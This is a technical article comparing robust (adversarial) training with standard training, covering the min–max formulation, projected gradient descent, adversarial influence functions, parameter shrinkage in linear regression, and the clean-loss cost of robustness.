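# How robust optimisation changes learned parameters and prediction losses compared with standard training

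## Standard training, robust training and the quantities that compare them

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each pairing an input, such as an image or a row of medical measurements, with the output the model should predict. The model has adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function scores each prediction, giving values close to zero for good predictions and larger values for worse ones. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, chooses the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the unaltered examples.

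The average loss on the training data does not measure the loss on inputs a short distance away. From 2013 onwards, researchers reported that accurate image classifiers fail on adversarial examples, which differ from ordinary inputs by an amount that people often cannot perceive. Robust training accounts for such inputs by minimising the average worst-case loss, where the worst case for each input is the highest loss that any change permitted by a stated rule can cause. Standard and robust training generally produce different parameters, and therefore different losses on both ordinary and perturbed inputs.

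### The two training problems

Write x for the input, y for the correct output, θ for the parameters and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss. E stands for the average, either over a finite training set or over the whole distribution that produces the data. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, set the two problems next to each other in essentially this form:

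Standard training: minimise over θ the average E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ].

Robust training: minimise over θ the average E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

For fixed parameters and one example, the inner maximum in the second line is the largest loss that any perturbation δ of size at most ε, the perturbation radius, can produce. Because the maximum is inside the average, each example gets its own perturbation. The label y stays the same. This assumes that a perturbation within the radius never changes the right answer. The outer minimum is taken over θ and gives the lowest average of these worst-case losses. Adversarial training is robust training of this kind, with a small ball around each input as the perturbation set.

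What counts as small depends on the norm ‖δ‖. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. Each norm has a dual norm, which measures how much a perturbation of size one can achieve against a given vector w:

‖w‖* = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of δ·w.

For w = (3, −4) the three cases come out as follows.

| Norm that limits δ | Best δ of size one | δ·w | Dual norm |
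|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1) | 7 | ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 | ℓ2 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −1) | 4 | ℓ∞ |

A small perturbation δ changes a smooth loss by roughly δ·g, where g is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. The largest possible increase is therefore about ε times the dual norm of g. As the table also shows, an adversary under an ℓ∞ limit shifts every coordinate by the full ε, while one under an ℓ1 limit applies the entire perturbation to the most sensitive coordinate.

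### From adversarial examples to a min–max problem

Robust optimisation is older than its use in training models. It deals with optimisation problems whose data are uncertain, where a slight correction to the data may make the original best solution poor or even impossible. The usual remedy is to choose the solution with the best worst case over an "uncertainty set" of possible data. Adversarial training began more as a practical fix, in which researchers generated adversarial examples and fed them back into training.

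In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) wrote network training as a min–max problem with an uncertainty set around each training point. They showed that an earlier method, which mixes the clean loss with the loss on gradient-shifted inputs, is a variant of this formulation. Their algorithm takes one step on each input to increase the loss, then one step on the parameters to reduce it. No parameter update uses the original inputs directly. They expected training to take about twice as long as usual. With the ℓ1 version of the attack, they could make a network misread some handwritten digits by changing a single pixel.

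Two years later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* around the min–max problem, which they traced back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They valued it mainly because it gives a guarantee that if the inner maximum is small for an example, no allowed perturbation of that example can make the loss large, whatever method an attacker uses.

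The guarantee is only as good as the solution of the inner problem, and for a deep network nobody has a formula for that. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point in the ball around x, computes the input gradient there, takes a step that increases the loss, and, if the step has left the ball, moves back to the nearest point inside. Then it repeats. For an ℓ∞ ball one round is

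x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(input gradient at x(t)) ],

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the ball, which in this case just clips every coordinate to within ε of its original value. (The procedure climbs the loss; the word "descent" comes from treating it as descent on the loss with its sign reversed.) A single step of size ε from x itself is the fast gradient sign method, the cheap attack that earlier work had used. Once the attack has produced its perturbed inputs, the training algorithm computes the gradient with respect to θ at those inputs and updates the parameters as usual.

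To test how close projected gradient descent comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot rule out an isolated, much higher maximum that gradients do not lead to. Because an attack produces one allowed perturbation, the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the inner maximum. All later measurements of robust loss that use projected gradient descent may therefore underestimate the true value.

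### Comparing the two solutions

Most work on robust training has studied how well it resists attack. In *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020) studied how it changes the model's parameters, and how the resulting model's loss on the original data compares with the lowest loss achievable on that data. Exact answers are hard to compute because solving the robust problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general), even for quadratic models when the perturbation set is a polyhedron. They therefore use the adversarial influence function, which is the rate at which the robust solution changes as the perturbation radius grows from zero.

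A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let L(θ, ε) be the average loss of parameters θ after the worst perturbation of size at most ε. Then L(θ, 0) is the clean loss, and L(θ, ε) with ε above zero is the robust loss. Let θ(ε) be the robust minimiser, the parameters that make L(θ, ε) smallest; θ(0) is then the standard minimiser, because with a radius of zero the robust problem becomes the standard one. Three differences follow:

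- The parameter shift is θ(ε) − θ(0).
- The clean-loss cost is L(θ(ε), 0) − L(θ(0), 0), the extra loss on unperturbed data that comes with robust training. Deng and colleagues call it ε-sensitivity or adversarial cost.
- The robust gain is L(θ(0), ε) − L(θ(ε), ε), the loss on perturbed data that robust training saves.

Papers usually give ε as the maximum length of a perturbation, but Deng and colleagues give it as a fraction of the average norm of an input. For MNIST images, the average ℓ2 norm is 9.21, so an ε of 0.01 in their units permits a perturbation of length up to 0.092.

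The four losses always fall in the same order:

L(θ(0), 0) ≤ L(θ(ε), 0) ≤ L(θ(ε), ε) ≤ L(θ(0), ε).

The three inequalities follow from the definitions. The first holds because θ(0) minimises the clean loss over all parameters. The second holds because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, so at θ(ε) the worst-case loss on each example is at least as high as the clean loss. The third holds because θ(ε) minimises the robust loss over all parameters. Therefore, compared with standard training, robust training cannot lower the clean loss or raise the robust loss.

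The two ends of the chain differ by the amount that the worst perturbation raises the standard model's loss. This difference is the sum of the increase in clean loss from robust training, the reduction in worst-case loss from robust training, and the amount that the worst perturbation still raises the robust model's loss. None of the three can be negative, so none can exceed the total. If perturbations barely raise the standard model's loss, robust training can only slightly increase clean loss or reduce worst-case loss.

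The argument requires that both minimisers are exact and that all four losses are averages over the training data. Experiments often do not meet these conditions. Shaham and colleagues found that a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations classified 99.33% of clean MNIST test images correctly, against 99.09% for the standard network. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 91.36% and 90.79%. These results do not contradict the chain, because they are accuracies rather than losses and come from held-out images, where robust training can help by reducing overfitting. The robust network can therefore have a lower clean loss than the standard network on test data. A lower clean loss on the training data would show that standard training had stopped short of its minimum.

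When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, θ(0) is not unique, and the parameter shift depends on which setting is chosen as θ(0). The order of the losses is the same for every choice.

### Two neighbouring ideas

"Robust" has an older, almost opposite meaning in statistics, where it refers to methods for handling training data that contain outliers or errors. In Peter Huber's contamination model, which the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes, the observed data come from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary contaminating one. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the contrast by the order of events. In robust statistics, contamination happens before the statistician chooses the parameters θ, so the statistician can try to undo it. This permits an optimistic min–min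 procedure, which minimises the loss over both θ and the plausible clean versions of the data. Robust training guards against a change that comes after θ is chosen, when it is too late to correct for it, so it uses a min–max procedure, which chooses θ to minimise the worst-case loss.

A min–min procedure can discount an outlier as a probable error, whereas robust training treats it as valid data and lets the adversary increase its loss further. Both problems arise when a model is trained on contaminated data for use in a hostile environment. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) models them as separate stages, with contamination before the training sample and a shift between training and test after it. Shared vocabulary makes the two fields easy to confuse. The term "distributional robustness" comes from robust statistics, but distributionally robust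 optimisation is a min–max method that perturbs the whole data distribution, for instance within a Wasserstein ball. Deng and colleagues also took the influence function from robust statistics, where it describes the effect of contaminating a small fraction of the data.

Sharpness-aware minimisation is closer to robust training, because it is also a min–max problem. It perturbs the parameters instead of the inputs, and minimises the largest loss at θ + v over all v of size at most ρ. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced it to find parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low training loss, with the aim of better predictions on new data. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) compares the two objectives and suggests that resistance to weight perturbations may bring some resistance to input perturbations,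 since a layer of a network combines its weights and inputs arithmetically. This is an intuition about networks rather than a theorem, and the two objectives differ even in a model with one parameter.

### A running example

Let the input x and a noise term be independent standard normal variables, and let y = 2x + noise. The model predicts θx, where θ is the only learned parameter. The loss is the squared error (y − θx)². The adversary may move x by at most ε in either direction.

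Write r = y − θx for the residual, the error before any perturbation. Moving x to x + δ changes it to

y − θ(x + δ) = r − θδ.

As δ runs from −ε to ε, the term θδ takes every value between −ε|θ| and ε|θ|. The size of the error can therefore never exceed |r| + ε|θ|, and it reaches that value when the adversary pushes the prediction directly away from y, that is, when −θδ has the same sign as r. (If r is zero, either direction will do.) Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so

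worst squared error = (|r| + ε|θ|)².

The problem no longer contains an inner maximum, so no attack algorithm is necessary. The same argument works with many inputs once the dual norm of θ replaces |θ|. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove this for any norm in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. An earlier paper, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022), uses the identity to show that the robust loss is convex in the parameters, so any local minimum is a global one.

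In sharpness-aware minimisation, the adversary moves θ by at most ρ and leaves x unchanged, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ρ|x|)². The added term ρ|x| depends on the size of the input, which training cannot change. In robust training the added term is ε|θ|, which training can reduce by making θ smaller.

To get the robust loss, average the worst squared error over the data. Since y = 2x + noise, the residual is r = (2 − θ)x + noise, a normal variable with mean zero and variance

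s² = (2 − θ)² + 1.

The average of r² is s². The average of |r| is s√(2/π), because a standard normal variable has mean absolute value √(2/π), about 0.80. Expanding the square and averaging term by term gives

L(θ, ε) = s² + 2ε|θ|s√(2/π) + ε²θ².

In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) derive this formula for any number of independent normal inputs under ℓ2 perturbations. The example is their result with one input, a true coefficient of 2 and a noise variance of 1. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) state the formula for correlated inputs and arbitrary norms, again with the dual norm in place of |θ|. They point out a conflict in it, since the true coefficient minimises the clean loss while θ = 0 minimises the dual norm. In the example, θ = 2 has a clean loss of 1, which a radius of 0.1 raises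 to about 1.36. At θ = 0, perturbing x has no effect, but the clean loss is 5.

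## How far the learned parameters move under small perturbations

In the running example, the robust minimiser at a radius of 0.1 is 1.914, compared with the standard value of 2. Finding it takes a numerical search, even though the robust loss has a formula. Most models have no such formula, so training has to run an attack at every step. The adversarial influence function of Deng and colleagues is the rate at which the minimiser starts to move as the radius increases from zero. It depends only on derivatives at the standard minimiser, so computing it requires no robust training.

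### A penalty on the input gradient

The largest rise in the loss that a small perturbation can cause on one example is about ε‖g‖*, where g is the input gradient, and the error in this estimate is of order ε². Averaging over the data gives

L(θ, ε) = L(θ, 0) + ε G(θ) + terms of order ε², where G(θ) = E‖∇x ℓ(θ; x, y)‖*.

For small ε, robust training is standard training plus a penalty on the average size of the input gradient, weighted by ε. The gradient is measured by its ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attack and by its ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attack. Weight decay, by contrast, penalises the squared length of θ regardless of the data. The gradient penalty does not increase when a parameter grows if the loss stays equally sensitive to the input.

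In linear regression with squared error, the input gradient is −2rθ, where r is the residual, so G(θ) = 2E|r|·‖θ‖*. Multiplying G(θ) by ε gives the middle term of the exact robust loss in the running example.

### From the penalty to the parameter shift

At the robust minimiser, the gradient of L(θ, 0) + εG(θ) must be zero, up to terms of order ε². Close to the standard minimiser θ(0), the gradient of the clean loss is approximately H(θ − θ(0)), where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Setting H(θ(ε) − θ(0)) + ε∇G(θ(0)) to zero and solving gives

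θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇G(θ(0)).

The model's sensitivity to its input grows fastest along the vector ∇G, and the robust solution moves against it. The inverse Hessian makes the step longer in directions where the clean loss curves little and shorter where it curves sharply.

This argument is incomplete, because a good approximation to a function may have a derivative that differs greatly from the function's own. Deng and colleagues work with the true worst-case loss instead, and use Danskin's theorem to differentiate the maximum. Suppose h(θ, δ) is differentiable in θ, its gradient is continuous in θ and δ together, and δ ranges over a compact (closed and bounded) set. Then the maximum of h over δ has a derivative in every direction. If a single δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of the maximum is ∇θ h(θ, δ*), so one can treat δ* as fixed when differentiating. Adversarial training uses the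 same fact when it computes the parameter gradient at the attacked inputs.

The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Let δᵢ be the worst perturbation of example i. By Danskin's theorem, the average of ∇θ ℓ(θ(ε); xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the n examples is zero at the robust minimiser.
2. Expand this average around θ(0) and the original inputs. The average parameter gradient there is zero, because θ(0) minimises the clean loss. What remains is 0 ≈ H(θ(ε) − θ(0)) + (1/n) Σ Mᵢδᵢ. The matrix Mᵢ holds the mixed derivatives of the loss, which measure how the parameter gradient changes when the input moves.
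3. As ε shrinks, δᵢ/ε approaches φᵢ, the perturbation of size one with the largest inner product with the input gradient of example i.
4. Divide by ε and let it go to zero. The adversarial influence function is −H⁻¹Φ, where Φ = (1/n) Σ Mᵢφᵢ.

Both derivations give the same vector, Φ = ∇G. The dual norm of an input gradient is a maximum over perturbations of size one, so by Danskin's theorem the gradient of that norm with respect to θ is Mᵢφᵢ.

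Deng and colleagues claim in an appendix lemma that at the minimum of a worst-case loss, the parameter gradient is zero for every worst perturbation. This is true only when there is a single worst perturbation. For example, |θ| is the larger of θ and −θ, which tie at its minimum but have slopes of 1 and −1 there. The mistake does not affect the result under an ℓ2 attack, since a nonzero input gradient rules out ties once ε is small enough.

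### The theorem and its conditions

Deng and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the formula −H⁻¹Φ under these assumptions:

- The inputs, outputs and parameters range over compact sets.
- For every output y, the loss has three continuous derivatives in θ and x jointly.
- The average training loss is twice differentiable and strongly convex in θ, and its Hessian at θ(0) is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction.
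- For any fixed set of perturbations, the average perturbed loss is differentiable in θ, with a gradient that is continuous in θ and the perturbations.
- The standard minimiser lies in the interior of the parameter set.
- At the standard minimiser, no training example has an input gradient of zero.

For an attack in the ℓp norm, let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and let gₖ be the k-th coordinate of an example's input gradient. The k-th coordinate of φ is

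|gₖ|^(q−1) / (Σⱼ |gⱼ|^q)^(1/p) · sign(gₖ).

When p = 2, φ is g/‖g‖₂, so the adversary moves in the direction of the gradient. When p = ∞, the powers drop out and φ is sign(g), the direction used by the fast gradient sign method.

Deng and colleagues define the radius relative to the average input norm, so their Φ has that norm as an extra factor. In the running example the mean of |x| is 0.80, so an absolute radius of 0.1 is about 0.125 in their units. The formulas here use absolute radii and omit the factor.

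The inverse Hessian is the hardest part to compute. With p parameters, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is too many for a large network. But Φ is a single vector, so we only need to solve one linear system. Iterative methods can do that using products of the Hessian with vectors, without storing the matrix.

### Linear regression: shrinkage

For linear regression, H is 2Σ, where Σ = E[xxᵀ], and the gradient of G has two parts:

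∇G(θ) = 2E|r| · ∇‖θ‖* − 2‖θ‖* · E[sign(r)x].

If the noise is independent of the inputs and symmetric around zero, then positive and negative residuals are equally likely at every x, and the second part vanishes at the standard minimiser. The shift is

θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε E|r| Σ⁻¹ ∇‖θ‖*.

Under an ℓ2 attack, with uncorrelated inputs of variance σ², the shift in the learned parameters becomes −ε(E|r|/σ²) · θ/‖θ‖₂. Every coefficient shrinks by the same proportion, and the total distance moved is proportional to the mean absolute residual, because the same change to an input raises squared error more where the error is already large. This distance does not depend on the overall size of the coefficients, whereas under a small amount of weight decay it grows with their size. An ℓ∞ attack shrinks every nonzero coefficient by the same absolute amount, so small coefficients reach zero first.

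Coefficients shrink less uniformly when the inputs have unequal variances. Under an ℓ2 attack, a coefficient on an input with variance 0.01 moves a hundred times as far as an equal coefficient on an input with variance 1, because changing it increases the clean loss much less.

Deng and colleagues' appendix has a sign error in its calculation for the linear case. It gives the input gradient of ½(y − θ·x)² as a positive multiple of (y − θ·x)θ, when it should be (θ·x − y)θ. With the wrong sign, robust training would enlarge the coefficients. Their formula for general regression models has the correct sign, and the error does not affect the increase in clean loss because that increase is quadratic in the parameter shift.

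In the running example, the noise has variance 1, so E|r| at θ = 2 is √(2/π), or 0.798. At ε = 0.1 the predicted shift is −0.0798, which puts the robust minimiser at 1.920. For the exact answer, write u = 2 − θ and s = √(u² + 1), and set the derivative of the exact robust loss to zero:

u − 0.798εs + 0.798ε(2 − u)u/s − ε²(2 − u) = 0.

At ε = 0.1 the solution is u = 0.0861, so θ(0.1) is 1.914. Repeating this for other radii shows how the approximation deteriorates:

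| Radius ε | First-order formula | Exact robust minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.960 | 1.958 |
| 0.1 | 1.920 | 1.914 |
| 0.2 | 1.840 | 1.817 |
| 0.5 | 1.601 | 1.459 |

The exact solution moves further than the formula because the term ε²θ², which a first-order theory drops, also favours a smaller θ.

An adversary with radius ε adds ε‖θ‖* to each absolute residual, and the formula works when this addition is small relative to a typical residual. In the running example, the formula underestimates the shift by about a tenth of the predicted value at a radius of 0.13. A model with larger coefficients or less noise reaches the same error at a much smaller radius.

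### Two numerical checks

Deng and colleagues tested the formula on two problems, using projected gradient descent to find the robust solutions. In the simpler one, they drew 500 inputs from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and set y = 2x₁ − 3.4x₂ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. They divided the measured parameter shift by ε and computed the distance between the result and the adversarial influence function. This distance fell gradually towards zero as ε decreased, as the formula predicts. They could not make ε arbitrarily small, because projected gradient descent finds neither minimiser exactly, and dividing its small errors by a tiny ε makes them large.

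The design is easy in that the loss is convex and the inputs are uncorrelated. For an ℓ2 attack, the shrinkage formula can be worked out by hand. The mean absolute residual is 0.080 and the mean input norm is 1.25, so the coefficients move at a rate of 0.1 in Deng and colleagues' units. At a relative radius of 0.01, a coefficient vector of length 3.94 should shrink by only 0.001. But the design is also demanding, because the noise is so low compared with the coefficients that the formula is already off by a tenth at an absolute radius of about 0.007, one twentieth of the corresponding radius in the running example.

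The other check uses kernel regression on MNIST. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and the model predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, ΣⱼK(x, xⱼ)θⱼ, with one parameter θⱼ per training example. Deng and colleagues minimise the average squared error plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², which makes the Hessian positive definite even when some training examples are redundant. The adversary's problem is more complicated than before because moving one training input changes its similarity to all the others, and therefore changes every prediction. The derivation still works if the gradient of the whole training loss with respect to an example's input replaces the input gradient of that example's loss alone.

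Their kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which links this model to neural networks. When a network with one hidden layer is extremely wide, gradient descent barely moves its individual weights from their random starting values, and the network behaves almost like a linear function of those weights. Its predictions after training approach those of kernel regression with a fixed kernel. For inputs of length one and a particular network with rectified linear units, that kernel is

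K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / (2π).

Deng and colleagues computed the discrepancy between the formula and the robust solution on 300 randomly drawn MNIST images, averaging over ten draws. The discrepancy again shrank with ε but was larger than in the two-dimensional problem. They attribute the larger discrepancy to the dimension of the images. The experiment confirms the formula for a nonlinear model of real data. It is weaker evidence about networks, because θ here is a list of weights on training images rather than a network's parameters, and because the adversary also moves the training images that the model compares its inputs to.

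### The classical influence function

Frank Hampel described the influence function of robust statistics in 1974, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. The paper estimates how the parameters would change if one training example z counted for slightly more in the average loss. The same kind of expansion gives a rate of −H⁻¹∇θ ℓ(θ(0); z) per unit of extra weight. Removing the example changes its weight by −1/n, so the formula predicts the effect without retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted changes in a test loss closely matched the actual ones.

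Koh and Liang also work out what happens when an input x changes to x + δ in the training set. For small δ the shift is approximately

−(1/n) H⁻¹ M δ,

where M is the matrix of mixed derivatives for that example. Replace δ with εφᵢ, add up the shifts for all n examples, and the result is exactly ε times the adversarial influence function. Robust training is, to first order, a modification of every training input at once, each in the direction that most increases its own loss. This explains why the robust shift does not fade as the training set grows, while the influence of a single example falls as 1/n.

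An adversary can also use the same matrices to increase the loss on one chosen test image. Koh and Liang did this by altering training images for a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only its top layer. An imperceptible change to one of the 1,800 training images reversed the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Changing ten training images reversed the prediction on all but one. Small input changes can therefore have a large effect on learned parameters when they push the parameters in a direction where the training loss rises slowly, which the inverse Hessian measures.

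### Kinks, flat directions and competing minima

If an example's input gradient is zero at θ(0), there is no single worst direction, and φᵢ is undefined. The size of the gradient then has a kink at θ(0), like |θ| at zero, which penalises movement in either direction. The robust solution may still move in proportion to ε, but −H⁻¹Φ no longer gives the rate. When a linear regression fits every training example exactly, every example has such a kink, and together they can keep the solution at θ(0).

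With the logistic loss, the input gradient of a linear classifier is zero only if θ is zero. But when the classifier is confident and correct on an example, the loss is nearly exponential in the margin, and the worst perturbation multiplies it by about exp(ε‖θ‖*). At ε‖θ‖* = 2, the loss increases by 6.4 times its original value, while the first-order formula gives an increase of only 2 times. The theorem still applies, but when the weights are large, it applies only for very small radii.

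Under an ℓ∞ attack the listed conditions are not quite enough, because a single zero coordinate in the input gradient produces a tie. For example, if two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and only the first affects y, the standard solution has θ₂ = 0. Deng and colleagues set the sign of zero to zero, and the formula then gives rates of change of −1.33E|r| for θ₁ and +0.67E|r| for θ₂. In the true robust solution, θ₁ changes at a rate of −E|r| and θ₂ stays at zero. Estimates from finite data are seldom exactly zero, but a coefficient close to zero reaches the kink at a small radius, and the formula is wrong beyond that radius.

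Koh and Liang found that classical influence estimates for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which has a corner, greatly exaggerated the effect of removing examples. When they smoothed the corner in the influence calculation, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose to 0.95. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) likewise defines its influence functions for smooth activation functions, then extends them to non-smooth networks by smoothing.

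If the Hessian is singular, H⁻¹ does not exist, and the shift may shrink more slowly than ε as ε goes to zero, even with a unique minimiser. For example, if the clean loss behaves like t⁴ at a distance t from its minimum, and the penalty adds 4εt, the minimiser moves to t = −ε^(1/3), so a radius of 0.001 moves it by 0.1. Deng and colleagues' definition allows for other powers of ε, but in all their worked cases the shift is proportional to ε.

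When standard training has several global minimisers, the robust solution can be far from the standard one even at a very small perturbation radius ε. For example, if a dataset contains the input x twice, with y = 2x + noise, any coefficients that add up to 2 give the same clean loss, so standard training could return (2, 0). Under an ℓ2 attack, the penalty is proportional to √(θ₁² + θ₂²), which among these solutions is smallest at (1, 1). The robust minimiser therefore lies near (1, 1) for any small ε, about 1.41 from (2, 0). Because this shift does not vanish as ε goes to zero, it has no finite rate of change there. Gradient descent started from zero would have found (1, 1) even without the attack, and the shift from that solution is small and regular. In general, the penalty makes robust training select, as ε goes to zero, the standard minimisers with the smallest average input gradient.

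Some flat directions do not cause this trouble. In a network with rectified linear units, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. The Hessian is singular along that direction, but the input gradients do not change either, so the perturbation does not move the solution along it. The harmful directions change the function between the training points while leaving the training loss constant, and large networks typically have many of them.

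Deng and colleagues partly relax the convexity assumption. Their theorem still holds for a loss with many local minima if the global minimum is unique, has a positive definite Hessian, and is "well-separated", meaning that parameters outside any neighbourhood of it have a loss higher by some fixed margin. The margin also limits the radius ε over which the formula is useful. If a competing minimum has a clean loss of 1.02 instead of 1.00 but an average input gradient of 2.5 instead of 3, its smaller penalty makes it the better choice once ε passes about 0.04. The formula does not predict this switch because it only describes movement near the original minimum.

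### Networks that stop before the minimum

Researchers usually stop training a deep network before it reaches any minimum. For this case, Deng and colleagues borrow an approach from Koh and Liang. They replace the loss with its quadratic approximation around θ̃, the parameters at which training stopped, and add λI to the Hessian, with λ large enough to remove any negative curvature. The theorem then applies to this surrogate problem.

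The surrogate makes the calculation possible, but the result depends partly on λ. In a direction where the loss has curvature h and the penalty's slope is c, the shift per unit of radius changes from −c/h to −c/(h + λ). With λ = 0.01, the size of the shift falls by about one per cent in a direction of curvature 1, and from 1,000c to 91c in a direction of curvature 0.001. In a perfectly flat direction it is 100c, where the factor of 100 comes entirely from λ. Because the gradient at θ̃ is not zero, the surrogate's minimum lies one damped Newton step away from θ̃, and the theorem describes movement from that minimum. Deng and colleagues report no experiment with the surrogate, so the evidence has to come from classical influence functions, which use the same damped Hessian.

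Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 iterations, at which point it had still not converged. They then removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and trained for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters. With λ = 0.01, the predicted and actual changes in loss had an encouraging correlation of 0.86. However, the network was tiny by later standards, and the most influential examples have the effects that are easiest to detect.

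Later tests went worse. As *IMU* (2025) recounts, Basu and colleagues found that architecture, depth, width and regularisation all affected the accuracy of influence estimates, which often failed to predict the results of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out to find the cause. They split the discrepancy between estimate and retraining into five parts:

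- Retraining from the original initialisation can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the current parameters.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from those parameters.
- When training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training.
- The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Iterative methods solve the linear system only approximately.

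Across their tasks, the initialisation, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the discrepancy. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates accurately answer another question, which they formalise as the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what happens when one changes the weight of an example while penalising both changes in the network's predictions on the training data and movement of its parameters. The following correlations are between estimated changes in test loss on MNIST and the changes under each procedure, for networks from which they removed random training examples one at a time:

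| Network | Retraining from the original initialisation | Retraining from the current parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual figures are imprecise because they are based on only twenty removals per network, and some rank correlations in the last column are lower, down to 0.52 for LeNet. The contrast between the columns is still clear.

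Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly builds on this diagnosis. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the classical formula is undefined in overparametrised networks, and follows Bae and colleagues in treating the damped version as exact for the proximal problem when it uses the Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix keeps the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss in the network's outputs, and has no negative curvature for the usual losses. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which estimates the influence of whole groups of examples, also takes the proximal response as its reference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also judges that the original form performs poorly in practice. Papers differ on how useful influence functions remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still regards them as a useful diagnostic for finding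 the training examples behind an error, while *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) argues that even efficient estimates are inaccurate without a correction for how sharply the validation loss curves.

The distinction between the two questions matters more for robust training than for finding mislabelled examples. An influence score can help find mislabelled examples without matching retraining, as long as it ranks the examples sensibly. But the parameter shift is defined as the difference between the solutions of two complete training problems. A network trained adversarially from a random initialisation may settle in a different region from the standard network, and no derivative at θ̃ can locate that region. The damped formula is better suited to predicting how a trained network would change under a little adversarial fine-tuning, with a penalty that keeps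 its parameters close to their starting values.

Even that prediction is less reliable than the correlations of 0.8 to 0.99 might imply, because those come from removing one example at a time. Robust training changes every example, and Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation became much less accurate as they removed a larger share of the training set. A small ε keeps each change small, but the changes can all push the parameters in the same direction, as they do when robust training shrinks the coefficients in linear regression. The approximation should be more accurate for wider networks, since Bae and colleagues found that its error fell as width increased, which is consistent with neural tangent kernel theory for very wide networks.

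## What robust training costs on clean data, and which models pay more

Robust training moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, but it raises the clean loss only in proportion to ε². The clean loss has zero slope at the standard minimiser, so a short step away raises it in proportion to the square of the step. An attack on the standard model raises the loss far more, in proportion to ε, because standard training brings the slope of the loss to zero with respect to the parameters but not the inputs.

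### The cost and the gain

Write a for the adversarial influence function −H⁻¹Φ, so that θ(ε) is approximately θ(0) + εa. Expanding the clean loss around θ(0) gives

L(θ(ε), 0) ≈ L(θ(0), 0) + ε a·∇L(θ(0), 0) + ½ε² aᵀHa.

The middle term is zero because θ(0) minimises the clean loss. The clean-loss cost is therefore

½ε² aᵀHa = ½ε² ΦᵀH⁻¹Φ,

plus terms that vanish faster than ε². Deng and colleagues use this formula to estimate the cost without any robust training. It is large when a change in the parameters quickly changes the model's sensitivity to its inputs, especially in directions where the clean loss curves little. If Φ has size c in a direction of curvature h, the parameters move by εc/h and the clean loss rises by ½ε²c²/h. Halving the curvature doubles the cost, because the parameters move twice as far.

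The damage to the standard model is εG(θ(0)) to first order, where G is the average size of the input gradient. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) gives the next term for losses that depend on the input only through a linear prediction θ·x:

damage ≈ ε‖θ‖* E|ℓ′| + ½ε²‖θ‖*² E[ℓ″],

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared error, |ℓ′| is 2|r| and ℓ″ is 2, so the expansion reproduces the exact formula of the running example. At ε = 0.1 the two terms are 0.319 and 0.040.

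To find the robust gain, consider the robust loss after a small step t from the standard minimiser:

L(θ(0) + t, ε) ≈ L(θ(0), ε) + ½tᵀHt + εΦ·t.

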